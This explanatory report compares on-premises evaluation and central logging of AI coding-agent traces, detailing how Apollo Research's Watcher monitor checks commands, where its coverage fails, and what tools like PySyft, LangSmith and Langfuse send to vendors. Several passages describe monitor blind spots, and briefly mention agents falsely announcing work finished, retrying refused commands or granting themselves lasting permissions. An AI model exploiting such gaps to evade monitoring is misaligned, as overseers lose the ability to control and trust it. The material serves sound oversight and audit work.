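# On-premises evaluation of AI systems and central logging by external auditors

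## Evaluation records, the parties and the places a record can be kept

Organisations that build or use AI systems increasingly have outside parties monitor, test or audit those systems. These parties work from records of what a system did. In on-premises evaluation, the records stay on machines the organisation controls. In central logging, the full records go to storage that the outside party runs. In other arrangements, only totals leave the organisation, or the outside party comes to the data. The choice affects how much the outside party can find out, how far others should believe its findings, and who could lose the data.

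Even the record of an ordinary session can contain customer data and passwords. A developer at a payments company asks a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands on its own, to fix a bug that makes some refunds fail. The agent searches the code, opens a few files and runs the tests. One test prints the name and email address of the customer whose refund failed. Another cannot reach the database, so the agent prints the settings file, including the database password, to see why. The agent then fixes the bug by changing four lines of the refund code, runs the tests again and pushes the change to the company's shared repository.

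The trace, or step-by-step record of the session, is far longer than the fix. It holds the developer's request, the text the agent read, every command with its output, and the final push. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found an average of about 46 tool calls per session. A tool call is one request by the model to take an action such as running a command or editing a file. The paper notes that the code change an agent submits shows only the outcome. Only the log shows which files the agent read and what it did when a test failed, so a colleague who reviewed just the refund fix would not learn that the password had been on the screen.

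The company has reasons to guard nearly all of this. Hugging Face's guide to uploading such files, *Agent Traces*, warns that they can include private code, personal data, secrets, screenshots and local file paths. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes how credentials get in through a key pasted into a prompt, a settings file that a tool read, or a connection string in an error message. Even developers who work in public leave such things behind. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from public repositories whose owners had opted in to logging. Before release, they ran one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers and another to remove credentials.

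The model's reasoning is the part most often missing. Only about 6,600 of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected include it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, explains that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The client gets a summary written by a different model or, by default on many recent models, an empty field. It also gets an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt but the client cannot. So a client that keeps every trace on its own disks may still be unable to read all of them.

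A grader (a rule, classifier or language model) produces several smaller records from a trace. The documentation for Apollo Research's *Watcher*, which monitors coding agents, describes the usual set. A language model scores the session from 1 to 10 on each of nine dimensions, such as credential exposure, where higher is worse, and writes an explanation. A score past a chosen threshold raises a flag. Summary figures then give the total number of sessions, the number flagged and a failure rate. The score depends partly on context, so the same action may score lower in a throwaway sandbox with fake data than on a live system with real credentials.

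These objects differ greatly in how much of the trace they contain. An explanation for the refund session might name the settings file, or even quote the password. The count contains almost nothing from the trace, and nobody can work back from it to the session. A count alone also doesn't show whether the agents were careless or the grader flagged too readily. Grader error is a real possibility. Baumann and colleagues, who used language models to label their own sessions, caution against taking the labels at face value.

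### Who sees what by default

The client, here the payments company, is the organisation whose AI system is monitored or evaluated, whether it built the system or only uses it. A vendor supplies the monitoring or evaluation software. An external auditor judges the client's system or practices and reports to someone other than the client's own staff. The fourth party, the model provider, runs the language model behind the agent.

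The model provider receives much of the content of an agent's session. A coding agent may run on the developer's laptop, but the model usually runs elsewhere, and whatever the agent reads must be sent to the model before the model can act on it. In the refund session, that includes the password. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that its coding agent sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, and that the company normally keeps commercial users' data for 30 days. OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Both companies offer to retain nothing, but only to customers they approve, and with exceptions for legal duties and some kinds of misuse. Anthropic also requires retention by default for its most capable generally available models. A client that wants to keep its traces in-house has therefore often shared most of their content with a provider before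 any vendor or auditor arrives, unless it runs an open model on its own hardware.

The client has the fullest copy, but it isn't always stored where it is useful. For example, Anthropic's agent stores session transcripts in plain text on the developer's own machine, for 30 days by default, and the client's security team doesn't see them until someone collects them.

The data a vendor can see depends on its software's settings, and the defaults differ between vendors. By default, Grafana's integrations for coding agents capture only the model's name, token usage (the amount of text processed), tool names and timing, not the conversation itself. OpenLIT captures full content unless the client switches this off. The external auditor starts with only public information and gets whatever else the client agrees to in a contract.

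Sometimes one organisation has two of these roles. When the client is an AI developer, it is its own model provider, so it can read the raw reasoning, and the model is one of the things it wants to protect.

### Two purposes

In self-monitoring, the client wants accurate results for its own use. The payments company wants to know whether its agents leak passwords so that it can stop them, and if it falsifies the results, it mostly misleads itself. People inside a company have mixed motives, and *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledges that entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Still, the managers who need accurate results also control the machines that produce them.

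In outside assurance, a third party relies on the result, such as a bank deciding whether to send refunds through the company or an insurer setting a premium, so the client may gain from a flattering answer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that a company's own statements rest on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders free of conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to assess risk. They add that deadlines put pressure on a developer's safety staff to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early. An auditor that hopes for another contract may also sense that favourable findings will help.

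Hiring an outsider does not by itself turn self-monitoring into assurance. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three jobs for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own evaluations, testing its claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise or extra staff. An assessor doing the third job is helping the developer monitor itself. The first two jobs are useful to a bank or an insurer only so far as the assessor's client cannot influence the outcome.

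Keeping data local is easy to defend for self-monitoring, because it leaves fewer copies of the password in fewer places and the party that needs the answer already has the evidence. Another argument is that it protects candour. NTIA reports a software trade group's warning that forcing firms to publish internal assessments would make them less thorough, because firms would look less hard for problems they then had to announce. Client control over the grader is also useful for self-monitoring. Apollo Research lets clients edit the grading prompts and set the thresholds, so a team with medical records can make detection of personal data stricter if it needs to.

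The same control is a weakness when the evaluation is meant to provide outside assurance. Suppose 12 of 200 sessions score 6 or more for credential exposure, and only 3 score 8 or more. Moving the threshold from 6 to 8 cuts the reported rate from 6% to 1.5% without any change in the agents' behavior. Leaving out sessions can also make results look better, even when it is unintentional. The dataset of Baumann and colleagues lacks logs from sessions whose work the developer threw away, so its average success score of 73.2 out of 100 is probably too high. They calculate that if developers had abandoned a tenth of all sessions, and each of those counted as zero, the average would drop to 65.9. A client could deliberately leave out such sessions to raise its average.

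Some experimental evidence supports treating honest and dishonest clients as different problems. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the audited model's inner layers, the number of queries they could make, and their size. More queries and a larger network helped more than inside access when the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Inside access was decisive in another task, where the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input and the auditor had to detect the swap. The audited models in both tasks were small classifiers built for the experiment, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to large systems. The direction of the results still makes sense, because more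 queries can make up for a lack of inside access when the auditor trusts the answers, but an auditor who doubts them needs to see where they come from.

Most real assurance does not involve that much doubt. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the second, they rely mainly on direct evidence but assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At the third, they would detect most concealment. Only at the fourth would they rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible in January 2026.

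### Four arrangements

Four arrangements for storing the records recur in practice. They differ in what information leaves the client and in what the external auditor has to take on trust.

| Arrangement | What leaves the client | What the outsider takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Everything local | No traces and no results | Whatever the client chooses to report |
| Aggregates sent out | Counts, rates, averages, summaries | That the client ran the agreed grader, unaltered, on all the traces |
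| Full traces sent out | The complete records | That the client sent every trace and changed none beforehand |
| Auditors brought to the data | The auditor's notes and conclusions | That the client showed the real systems and the full set of records |

If all records stay local, only the company and its model provider see the refund session. The vendor's software may have flagged the password, but the vendor does not know that. If the company sends out aggregates, an outsider learns that one session out of 200 exposed a credential last week, but cannot find out which credential it was or whether the grader was right. With full traces, the outsider can check both, but also holds the password and the customer's email address. Only full traces let an outsider regrade old sessions by its own standards, though they still omit any session that the client never logged.

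Bringing auditors to the data lets a person read the traces without moving them. The fullest version is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work on the client's premises with access like that of staff. Goyal and colleagues see a tradeoff between a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

These arrangements are not sharply distinct. A client can send out one row per session with the content removed, which reveals more than a total but much less than a trace. Richards and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of coding sessions whose publishers removed the prompts, the tool inputs and the agent's output, and a study of 13.5 million conversations that reported only aggregates. Both could show how heavily developers use agents without revealing a password printed during a session. A provider can accept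 similarly limited information from its customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a scheme in which automated systems examine content that stays on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

### Secrecy in both directions

Arguments about where to keep evaluation records usually start from the client's secrets. A company that only uses AI has its code, its customers' data and its credentials to protect. A developer also has a model to protect, and Goyal and colleagues note that even query access can let an outsider extract training data or train a copy of the model.

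The auditor also needs to keep its test questions and grading instructions secret. A client that sees the questions can train its model on them, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. A client that knows what the grader looks for can tune its agent to avoid those signs without changing the underlying behaviour. This is not a concern in self-monitoring, where the client may as well write the grading instructions itself. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test inputs and outputs without consent. They also suggest planting marker data among the test items, so that an auditor can check later whether a model was trained on them. Some items are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information that nobody should publish.

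Other people cannot judge or repeat secret tests. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should maximise transparency by default. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, it still allows evaluators to withhold hazardous test data and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. That approach seems workable for published research, but it is harder to apply in a commercial audit, where the client is the reader with the strongest interest in the test items.

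Where the work is done affects whose secrets are exposed. If the auditor's tests run on the client's computers, the client's data stays there, but whoever administers those computers can in principle read the questions and grading instructions. If the traces or the model go to the auditor, the tests stay private but the client's secrets are exposed. One technical attempt to protect both sides is the enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

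## How evaluation software runs inside a client's infrastructure

On-premises evaluation software has to capture what an agent does, assess it, and report the results to the people who review them, all on machines the vendor doesn't run. Apollo Research's Watcher does this for coding agents, and Apollo's public documentation is detailed enough to trace a command from a developer's laptop to the security team's dashboard. Apollo also runs the same software on its own servers for clients who prefer that, so comparing the two versions shows the benefits and responsibilities that come with hosting it.

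### From a command to a decision

Watcher runs a program on each developer's machine that registers hooks with the coding agent. A hook makes the agent call an outside program at a certain event, such as a new prompt, a tool call or the end of a session. Apollo Research's *Supported agents* lists three agents that the program can follow directly: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the payments company's agent wants to run a command, the hook passes the command to Watcher and the agent waits for an answer.

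The agent is idle while the checks run, so the quickest ones come first. Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* sets out the order. First, administrators can mark a tool as always allowed, always refused or always referred to a person, and that setting overrides the later checks. The next check uses command rules, which are text patterns that allow familiar commands, such as a plain file search, and refuse or refer others. Neither check needs a language model, and both run on the developer's machine.

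Commands that these checks don't settle go to the Watcher server, where a small, fast model does a first review, called triage. It approves the commands it scores as low-risk and passes all others to a larger model, the gateway, which scores them from 1 to 10. With the usual settings, Watcher allows a command with a low score and asks the developer whether to run one with a high score. Clients can also set a second threshold at which Watcher refuses the command without asking. According to Apollo Research's *Security*, the default models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for triage and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the gateway, so even a self-hosted deployment normally sends session content to outside companies for grading.

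Few commands reach the gateway. *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that, in Apollo Research's own traffic, the first checks settle 55% of actions, triage passes about 6% of all actions on to the gateway, and Watcher stops fewer than one in 1,000, either by refusing the action or by asking the developer. Richards and colleagues found an average of 46 tool calls per session on GitHub. At that average, about three calls per session would reach the gateway, and Watcher would interrupt the developer less than once in 20 sessions. Approving a harmful command is a worse triage mistake than passing on a harmless one, because no later check stops the harmful command, whereas checking a harmless one only takes a little more time and money. Apollo therefore chose a triage model that tends to pass on too much.

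The gateway's score measures how far the user has lost, or is about to lose, control of the agent or its surroundings. On Apollo Research's scale, actions that score 1 to 3 are harmless and Watcher should never block them. Merging code into a shared branch without the agreed review scores 6. Leaking a credential, destroying production data or sending a payment without permission scores 9. The score depends on whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. It also depends on what is likely to follow, so reading a password file scores higher if the agent has just read a malicious instruction on a web page.

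By this standard, Watcher would probably not interrupt the refund session described earlier. Apollo Research gives printing a secret in the terminal as an example of a score of 5, and by default Watcher interrupts only at 6 or above. The customer's name and email address are even harder to catch at this stage, because they appeared in the output of an ordinary test run and the gateway checks a command before it produces any output. A client could lower the threshold and accept more interruptions, but that would help only with the password.

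A system that holds commands for grading needs a rule for when grading fails or times out. Watcher prompts the developer to decide by default, and Apollo Research lets the client choose to have the command refused or allowed instead. Allowing commands keeps work moving, but if repeated failures pause the gateway, every command that needed a grade then runs without one. An agent may keep trying when commands are refused, so after two gateway refusals in a row, or ten since the developer last stepped in, Watcher refers the next refusal to the developer.

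Clients can also run Watcher in observe mode, in which it grades commands in the background and stops almost nothing. Apollo suggests this mode for tuning thresholds and measuring costs before a client turns on blocking.

### From a session to the dashboard

The program on the developer's machine checks commands and also uploads each session to the server. Apollo Research's *Deployment example* lists the server's main parts: an interface that receives uploads and runs the graders, a database, a web dashboard called the Analyzer, a scheduler, and a process that removes old content if the client has set a retention period. All run as containers, packaged programs that behave the same way on any suitable machine.

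The stored copy of a session is not always complete. Apollo Research's *Client* explains that the server shortens most tool outputs longer than 100,000 characters, keeping the first 75,000 and the last 25,000. It replaces the missing text with a marker containing the number of characters removed and a hash, a short code that anyone with the original text can recompute to confirm a match. Some content is unreadable from the start, such as most messages between Codex agents working together, which Codex encrypts so that only the model provider can read them.

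Earlier releases of Watcher scored sessions while they ran, on the nine dimensions mentioned above. The current release writes a short summary of each session and has a more thorough grader called Deep Review. Deep Review starts automatically once a session has been quiet for an hour, but only if the gateway scored at least one of its calls 7 or higher. It examines the whole session and rates its severity on the 1 to 10 scale, without interrupting the agent. Apollo Research also lets the session's owner and authorised staff request a Deep Review of any session.

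This saves money, but it limits what can be concluded from the figures. Apollo recommends session-level review for failures that no single command reveals, such as an agent announcing that it has finished when it hasn't. Such a session may contain no call scored 7, and then it gets no automatic Deep Review. The refund session would probably go unreviewed too. Apollo Research's *Concepts* cautions that a missing score does not mean low severity. An outsider who hears that the software flagged 12 sessions out of 200 therefore needs to know how many of the 200 had a thorough review.

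The Analyzer shows sessions, scores and explanations to people the client has authorised. By default it flags anything scored 7 or higher. A self-hosted client can define its own roles. Apollo Research's *Setup* gives the example of an auditor who can read totals and findings but not other people's transcripts. With this role, an external auditor could review the results on the client's premises without taking traces away, although the findings may quote passages from a session. The deployment also logs who has read other people's sessions, but this log stays on the client's machines.

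### The vendor's performance figures

Apollo advertises that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures, wrongly stops under 1% of benign tool calls and adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running the agents. These are the company's own measurements. To test accuracy, Apollo Research took real sessions from its own staff and from the public dataset of Baumann and colleagues and inserted failures of a chosen type and severity. This produced a test set of 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. With its default settings, Watcher caught 92.9% of the calls with a severity of 8 to 10, including every call at 9 or 10, and blocked none with a severity of 1 to 3.

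All the misses in that range were therefore at severity 8, a level that includes an agent giving itself lasting extra permissions. If the test set held equal numbers of 8s, 9s and 10s, Watcher missed about a fifth of the 8s. The headline figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where a grader and a human reviewer would probably disagree most often.

Apollo assessed cost and delay using 7,500 tool calls from its own recent coding sessions. The default settings slowed the agents by 6 to 8%. A cheaper configuration added 1 to 3% to the cost and caught 88.4% of the high-severity failures, but slowed the agents by 8 to 12%. Costs would differ for a company whose agents use a different mix of commands.

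Watcher would probably be less accurate on a new client's failures than this figure suggests, because Apollo wrote the severity scale, inserted the failures, and then adjusted the models, thresholds and the context given to the graders to do well on its own evaluations. The labels are another source of doubt. A research scientist at Apollo labelled more than 100 steps by hand, and the company then used language models to label many more, checking their output against the hand-labelled set. If those models and the graders miss the same failure, the evaluation would not count it as an error.

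The tested configuration is also out of date. It used GPT-5.6 Luna for triage, but Apollo Research now lists GPT-6 Luna. The published percentages don't measure the newer model, which may well be better. Clients that self-host can also substitute other models, which Apollo cautions may perform worse.

### Hosted by the vendor or by the client

According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the free version of Watcher uses Apollo's cloud for grading and session history, and teams that want to host it themselves have to contact the company. The self-hosted version uses mostly the same software.

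| Part | Hosted by Apollo | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks and command rules | Developers' machines | Developers' machines |
| Stored traces | Apollo's database, on Amazon servers in London | The client's database |
| Grading | Apollo's servers, calling outside models | The client's servers, calling outside models by default |
| Review dashboard | Apollo's servers | The client's servers |
| Thresholds, rules and locks | The client's administrators | The client's administrators |
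| Grading prompts and models | Apollo | Apollo supplies both, and the client can change the models |
| Server updates | Apollo | The client |

Self-hosting changes who holds the traces and who does the maintenance, but the client sets the policy whether it or the vendor hosts the software. Apollo Research's *Organization settings* describes a single settings document that the client's administrators write and that developers' machines normally fetch every few minutes. Administrators can lock any value so that developers can't change it. They decide which commands to block, what score triggers a flag, and whether Watcher blocks anything at all. Outside parties therefore can't rely on vendor hosting to prevent lenient settings, but the vendor could regrade the traces it holds if the contract allowed it.

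In a version Apollo Research described earlier, clients could rewrite the prompts of the models that check commands. According to Apollo Research's *Graders*, Apollo now writes and updates those prompts, and clients can only add custom instructions, such as a ban on agents using a certain cloud service. Clients can still write their own graders and run them on demand. Each grade records the model and exact grader version that produced it, so an auditor could tell whether a fall in the failure rate coincided with a new grader. Deep Review ignores the custom instructions, so it may not flag an action that the gateway flagged for breaking the client's policy.

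The hosted version requires more trust in the vendor. Apollo Research's *Terms of Service* allow the company to use a client's data to improve its services, unless the client's plan provides otherwise. Apollo may also derive de-identified data, which it owns and can use to improve its grading. Clients may not submit health data without written consent, so a hospital would have good reason to self-host. A client can inspect how Apollo handles its personal data, but normally only once a year, with at least 30 business days' notice and at its own expense.

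Self-hosting removes most of these conditions but gives the client more work. The client provides the server, the sign-in system and accounts with the model companies. For each update, Apollo Research's *Update Watcher* tells the client's staff to back up the database, read the notes for every version they have skipped, and try the new release on one machine before the rest. They also have to trust the release, since it will run inside their network and read every trace. The installer compares the download with a published checksum, but Apollo Research acknowledges that this detects a corrupted download but not a compromised release channel.

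### Where a self-hosted monitor fails

Outdated software is a routine problem. The programs on developers' machines usually update to match the server's version within a few hours, but a company that distributes software through its own internal channel has to update them itself. The server rejects uploads from programs that are too old. It also stops grading their commands and, under the default settings, asks the developer about each one, which alerts the developer to the problem. A bad update is harder to undo. Apollo Research warns that database changes run in one direction only, and that restoring the server from a backup does not reverse changes already made on developers' machines.

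Configuration errors can go unnoticed for longer. Apollo Research's *MDM rollout*, a guide to installing Watcher through a company's device-management software, describes how a laptop with an outdated copy of the settings checks commands against different rules from the server's. If the scheduler isn't running, Watcher still records sessions and checks commands, but automatic Deep Reviews stop, and an outdated version of the database software stops requested ones as well. The dashboard then shows few severe sessions, as it would if the agents were behaving well. To find such faults, Apollo Research offers a drill in which an AI assistant on one developer's machine checks the installation, tries a few contained test actions and restores the settings afterwards.

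For anyone who relies on totals, the most serious gap is sessions that the hooks don't capture. Watcher records only supported agents, and only where someone has connected them. An agent that runs in a separate environment on the same laptop, or on another company's servers, may not appear in the records. Coverage also varies among supported agents. Watcher checks every Claude Code tool call before it runs, but it checks a Codex call beforehand only if Codex requests approval for it. It records the other Codex calls and, in observe mode, grades them afterwards.

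An inventory, off by default, lists the coding agents on each machine and shows whether Watcher receives their sessions. An external auditor who is given a failure rate should also ask for this inventory. If a fifth of the company's agents were never connected, the rate describes only the other four-fifths, which may be better managed.

Apollo can't easily fix such problems from outside because it can't see a self-hosted server. It supplies a script that collects diagnostic files, but someone at the client has to run it and decide what to send.

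### Sending the evaluation to the data

Watcher applies tests that the vendor and the client chose in advance. An external auditor often has its own question, and may need the answer only once. The auditor can then write the evaluation as a short program and send it to the client, which runs it and returns the answer.

PySyft, an open-source library from the non-profit OpenMined, manages this exchange. The data owner sets up a server that holds the real dataset and a mock version with the same structure but invented contents. The outsider can see only the mock data. It writes a program, tests it on that data and submits it with a request. The owner reads the code and approves or rejects it. Approved code runs on the real data inside the owner's systems, and the outsider receives only the result.

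Suppose an insurer's auditor wants to know how often the payments company's agents print a database password. The company publishes 50 invented sessions in the same format as the real ones. The auditor writes a program that searches every tool output for text that looks like a password, then returns the number of sessions searched and the number that contained a match. A reviewer at the company confirms that the program returns only these two counts and runs it on 20,000 real sessions. The auditor has used its own test without seeing any passwords, and the company knows that it has disclosed only the two counts.

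The approval step protects the company better than the auditor. It works well for a simple count, but a reviewer may struggle to tell what a long statistical analysis discloses. The auditor has to show its code, including the test questions, to the company it is judging, unless the code runs in an enclave. OpenMined has also used PySyft in enclaves. The auditor also can't tell from two numbers whether the company loaded all its sessions.

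This method also suits training data. Developers seldom publish the text they train their models on, yet outsiders have good reasons to search it, for instance to learn whether a model was trained on the questions in a public test. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group known for its open language models, worked with OpenMined to demonstrate remote analysis of non-public training data. A demonstration among cooperating organisations can show that the exchange works technically, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work with a developer that prefers to keep the answer hidden, because that developer would still decide which requests to approve.

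MedPerf, a larger example, is an open platform for testing medical AI models on patient data that stays in the hospital. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. A benchmark's organisers supply packaged programs that convert each hospital's data to a common format and calculate the scores. The hospital downloads the models under test, runs them on its own machines, and approves the scores before they go to a central server.

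A competition for models that outline brain tumours in scans used this approach across 32 institutions. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models did well on average, but their worst results revealed failures tied to particular data, which a test at one or two hospitals could easily have missed. The hospitals were judging other people's models and had little to gain from flattering scores, whereas the payments company would be reporting on its own agents. MedPerf's record is therefore little evidence that the method works when the data owner wants a certain answer.

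Human approval also makes the method slow. Auditors usually need to ask follow-up questions, and each one requires a new program and another review. If a review takes two working days, ten rounds take four weeks. The owner can approve a set of programs in advance, but then the auditor can ask only questions that someone anticipated.

Errors can be harder to deal with than delays. Real traces include things the maker of the mock data didn't expect, such as a shortened output or a tool missing from the mock sessions. If the program crashes on one of these, the error message may contain part of the trace, so the trace's owner may not want to release the message. Without it, the auditor has to guess what went wrong.

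A program that doesn't crash can be more misleading than one that does. If the payments company's passwords follow a pattern that the auditor's search doesn't recognise, the search returns zero, just as it would if no agent had printed one. The auditor could ask the company to copy a few real sessions, plant fake passwords in the company's own format in the copies, and run the search on them. If the search misses the fake passwords, the earlier zero isn't evidence that no agent printed a real one.

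## What still leaves a self-hosted deployment

The default graders in Apollo Research's Watcher run on other companies' machines, even when clients run the monitoring server on their own. When Apollo Research launched Watcher in February 2026, it said in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that sensitive agent logs never leave the control of clients who self-host, though in an early product description it told those clients to supply keys for Anthropic's and Google's models. The current installation guide, *Watcher Self-Host*, requires keys for Anthropic and OpenAI and makes Google's optional.

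Both statements can be true if "control" means deciding who gets the data. The lasting copy of every session is in the client's database, and grading sends none of it to Apollo. The client chooses the model companies, holds the accounts with them and agrees the data terms. But session content does leave the client's network, so the announcement does not mean that logs stay in the building. Once the content has left, the client depends on those data terms.

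### What the graders send

According to Apollo Research, with the default models, triage sends an excerpt of the session to OpenAI and the gateway sends one to Anthropic. Deep Review and the feature that writes short session summaries also send text to OpenAI. Most summaries reuse text that triage has already sent. If local rules settled every command, so that triage never received the session, the server writes the first summary from the stored transcript, which means that even an uneventful session goes to OpenAI.

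Suppose the payments company's developer ran the refund session in Claude Code, so Anthropic already has the database password. The next command that the local rules don't settle goes to OpenAI along with an excerpt of the transcript. If the excerpt includes the password, OpenAI has it too. If the company's commands are like those in Apollo's own traffic, triage would send OpenAI about 21 excerpts in a session of average length.

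The added exposure is smaller for a company that uses Codex. OpenAI already receives nearly everything in those sessions, and the new recipient, Anthropic, sees only excerpts for the few commands that reach the gateway, plus any session that OpenAI's model refused to Deep Review. The added exposure is largest for a company that runs an open model on its own hardware, because Watcher's default settings let two companies see sessions that no outsider saw before.

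If one provider supplies both the agent and all the graders, it learns little from grading beyond the client's custom rules and the scores. But it may keep the copy it receives for grading longer than the one it receives through the agent, because the client's zero-retention terms for its agents may not cover the grading account.

Apollo argues against relying on one provider. It reports that models from different companies have different blind spots, with GPT models tending to be too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning. It gives no figures, but the general idea is plausible, since a grader that shares the agent's biases is more likely to approve its mistakes. Adding a second provider makes the check more independent, but it also sends the client's data to another company.

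If OpenAI's model refuses a Deep Review because of content filters, Watcher retries once with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Sessions that contain attack code are probably the most likely to trigger a refusal, so some of the client's most sensitive security material may go to both companies.

Clients can limit what goes out. Apollo supports routing the grading calls through the client's own gateway, an internal server that forwards requests to the model companies. The client could program the gateway to record each request and remove credentials before forwarding it. If the gateway replaces a password with a label such as "password removed", the grader can still tell that the agent exposed one.

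### Sign-in, alerts, updates and support

Self-hosted Watcher sends no usage analytics, error reports or other telemetry to Apollo, and Apollo's list of the server's connections includes no licence check. Developers' machines send status reports to the client's server every 15 minutes, including whether someone has paused grading and when the laptop last started.

The client has to choose who handles sign-in. In one mode, the server uses WorkOS, a company that connects software to its customers' staff accounts, and Apollo runs the WorkOS environment. WorkOS receives no transcripts, but it handles staff identities, memberships and roles. Control over roles is arguably more sensitive than this data, because whoever administers the environment could in principle give an outsider a role that can read transcripts, provided the outsider can also reach the server. In the other mode, the client's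 own proxy checks each user and Watcher never contacts WorkOS.

Alerts are the easiest way for session content to spread by accident. If an administrator connects Slack, each notification includes the grader's summary and scores by default. An alert about a command can also include its arguments and file paths. Watcher removes credentials in common formats but can miss others, and it doesn't check whether people in the Slack channel have permission to read the session. A stricter setting leaves out summaries and raw tool content, but findings may still quote the transcript. Deleting a session from Watcher's database doesn't delete the copy in Slack.

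Updates mostly bring data into the deployment. The server downloads its software from Apollo's registry, and developers' machines download theirs from a public release page. The download requests contain no session data, though Apollo can presumably see through its registry which client is fetching which version. Apollo Research's *Supply chain security* explains how to download from internal copies of both sources instead.

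Apollo Research receives diagnostic files only if the client sends them. According to Apollo's *Operations*, the archive of these files holds service logs, configuration with secrets removed, software versions and summary figures on the database's health, but no session content. The script that collects the files may miss some secrets, so Apollo tells clients to review every file before sending the archive.

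Installation can also send secrets out of the deployment. Apollo wrote the setup guide as instructions for an AI assistant, preferably one with direct access to the server. The assistant generates the database password and writes it to the settings file, so if it runs on a hosted model, the model's provider probably receives the password to the database that will hold every trace. The guide lets staff enter their model keys themselves and warns the assistant against a command that would print every secret. A cautious client could also run the password step by hand or change the password afterwards.

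### What other tools send home

LangSmith, Langfuse and Braintrust are widely used tools for storing and evaluating traces from AI applications. With all three, clients can keep the traces on their own infrastructure, but the vendors still collect some data about the deployment by default.

LangChain, which makes LangSmith, divides the data that leaves a self-hosted deployment into three streams. The billing stream checks the licence and reports the number of traces and user seats. Clients can't turn it off unless they buy an offline licence. The operational stream reports timings, database performance and error messages, and the usage stream reports how many projects, datasets and other resources the client has. These two streams are on by default, but the client can turn off either one.

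Langfuse's *Telemetry* lists every field the software sends, including the software version, counts of traces and scores, and up to 30 of the users' email domains with the number of users at each. The software sends this data to PostHog, an outside analytics company, at most once every 12 hours. Government customers send nothing, and users of the free open-source version can switch telemetry off, but paying Enterprise customers can't because Langfuse uses the data to check licence compliance.

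In Braintrust's hybrid deployment, traces, datasets and model outputs stay in the client's cloud account, while Braintrust runs the web interface and sign-in and stores metadata such as project and experiment names. The client's servers also send health checks, system metrics and billing figures to Braintrust by default. Clients can change this, but Braintrust warns that its support staff will then find it much harder to monitor the deployment and diagnose problems.

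| Tool | What the vendor receives by default | Can the client switch it off? | When trace content leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher, self-hosted | No telemetry; sign-in data if Apollo manages sign-in | Yes, by using its own sign-in proxy | Grading by outside models; Slack alerts |
| LangSmith, self-hosted | Licence checks, usage counts, performance data, error messages, security contacts' email addresses | All but licence checks and billing counts | Features that use outside models |
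| Langfuse, self-hosted | Version, usage counts, users' email domains | Free version yes, Enterprise no; off for Government | Model connections and exports the client sets up |
| Braintrust, hybrid | Account data, project names, system metrics, billing figures | Telemetry yes; account data and names no | Outside models and exports the client enables |

The default telemetry is not meant to contain prompts or outputs, so it is far less sensitive than a grading call. But if the payments company gives its external auditor a Langfuse account, the telemetry may include the auditor's email domain and reveal which firm is auditing the company. A later section covers what else a recipient can infer from totals.

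LangChain's collector drops any measurement or attribute that isn't on its published list, but only after the data has left the client's network. The client has to trust LangChain to discard the unlisted data, whereas it could inspect a filter that ran on its own server.

Turning off a data stream may not delete what the vendor already has. LangSmith's usage reports include the email addresses of each organisation's security contacts, and LangChain keeps those addresses if a client simply disables the reports. To clear them, the client must disable contact reporting, wait for the next daily report to send an empty list, and then turn off the reports.

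The vendor may also store credentials. In Braintrust's hybrid version, keys for model providers stay in the client's account if staff set them up for a single project, but Braintrust stores keys set up for the whole organisation. The client's browsers also load the web interface from Braintrust and use it to fetch traces directly from the client's servers. The client therefore still has to trust that Braintrust's interface code doesn't send the traces elsewhere.

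*Security is a choice* (Stapleton-Gray, 2026) describes a version for clients that don't want to operate the data servers, in which Braintrust deploys, upgrades and repairs the software inside the client's cloud account. The traces stay in the same place, but Braintrust now operates the machines that process them. A client that says its traces are "in our own cloud" could mean either version.

Optional features can reveal more to the vendor than all of this telemetry. LangSmith's Engine, an agent that looks for problems in traces and proposes code fixes, needs a language model to read them. In *LangSmith Engine on self-hosted*, an earlier description of the feature, LangChain planned to run all the models itself and argued that quality would be less consistent if clients brought their own, but it now lets clients choose. If a client uses LangChain's models, requests may include trace content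 and source code, which LangChain says it doesn't store. If the client uses its own provider, LangChain receives only usage metadata.

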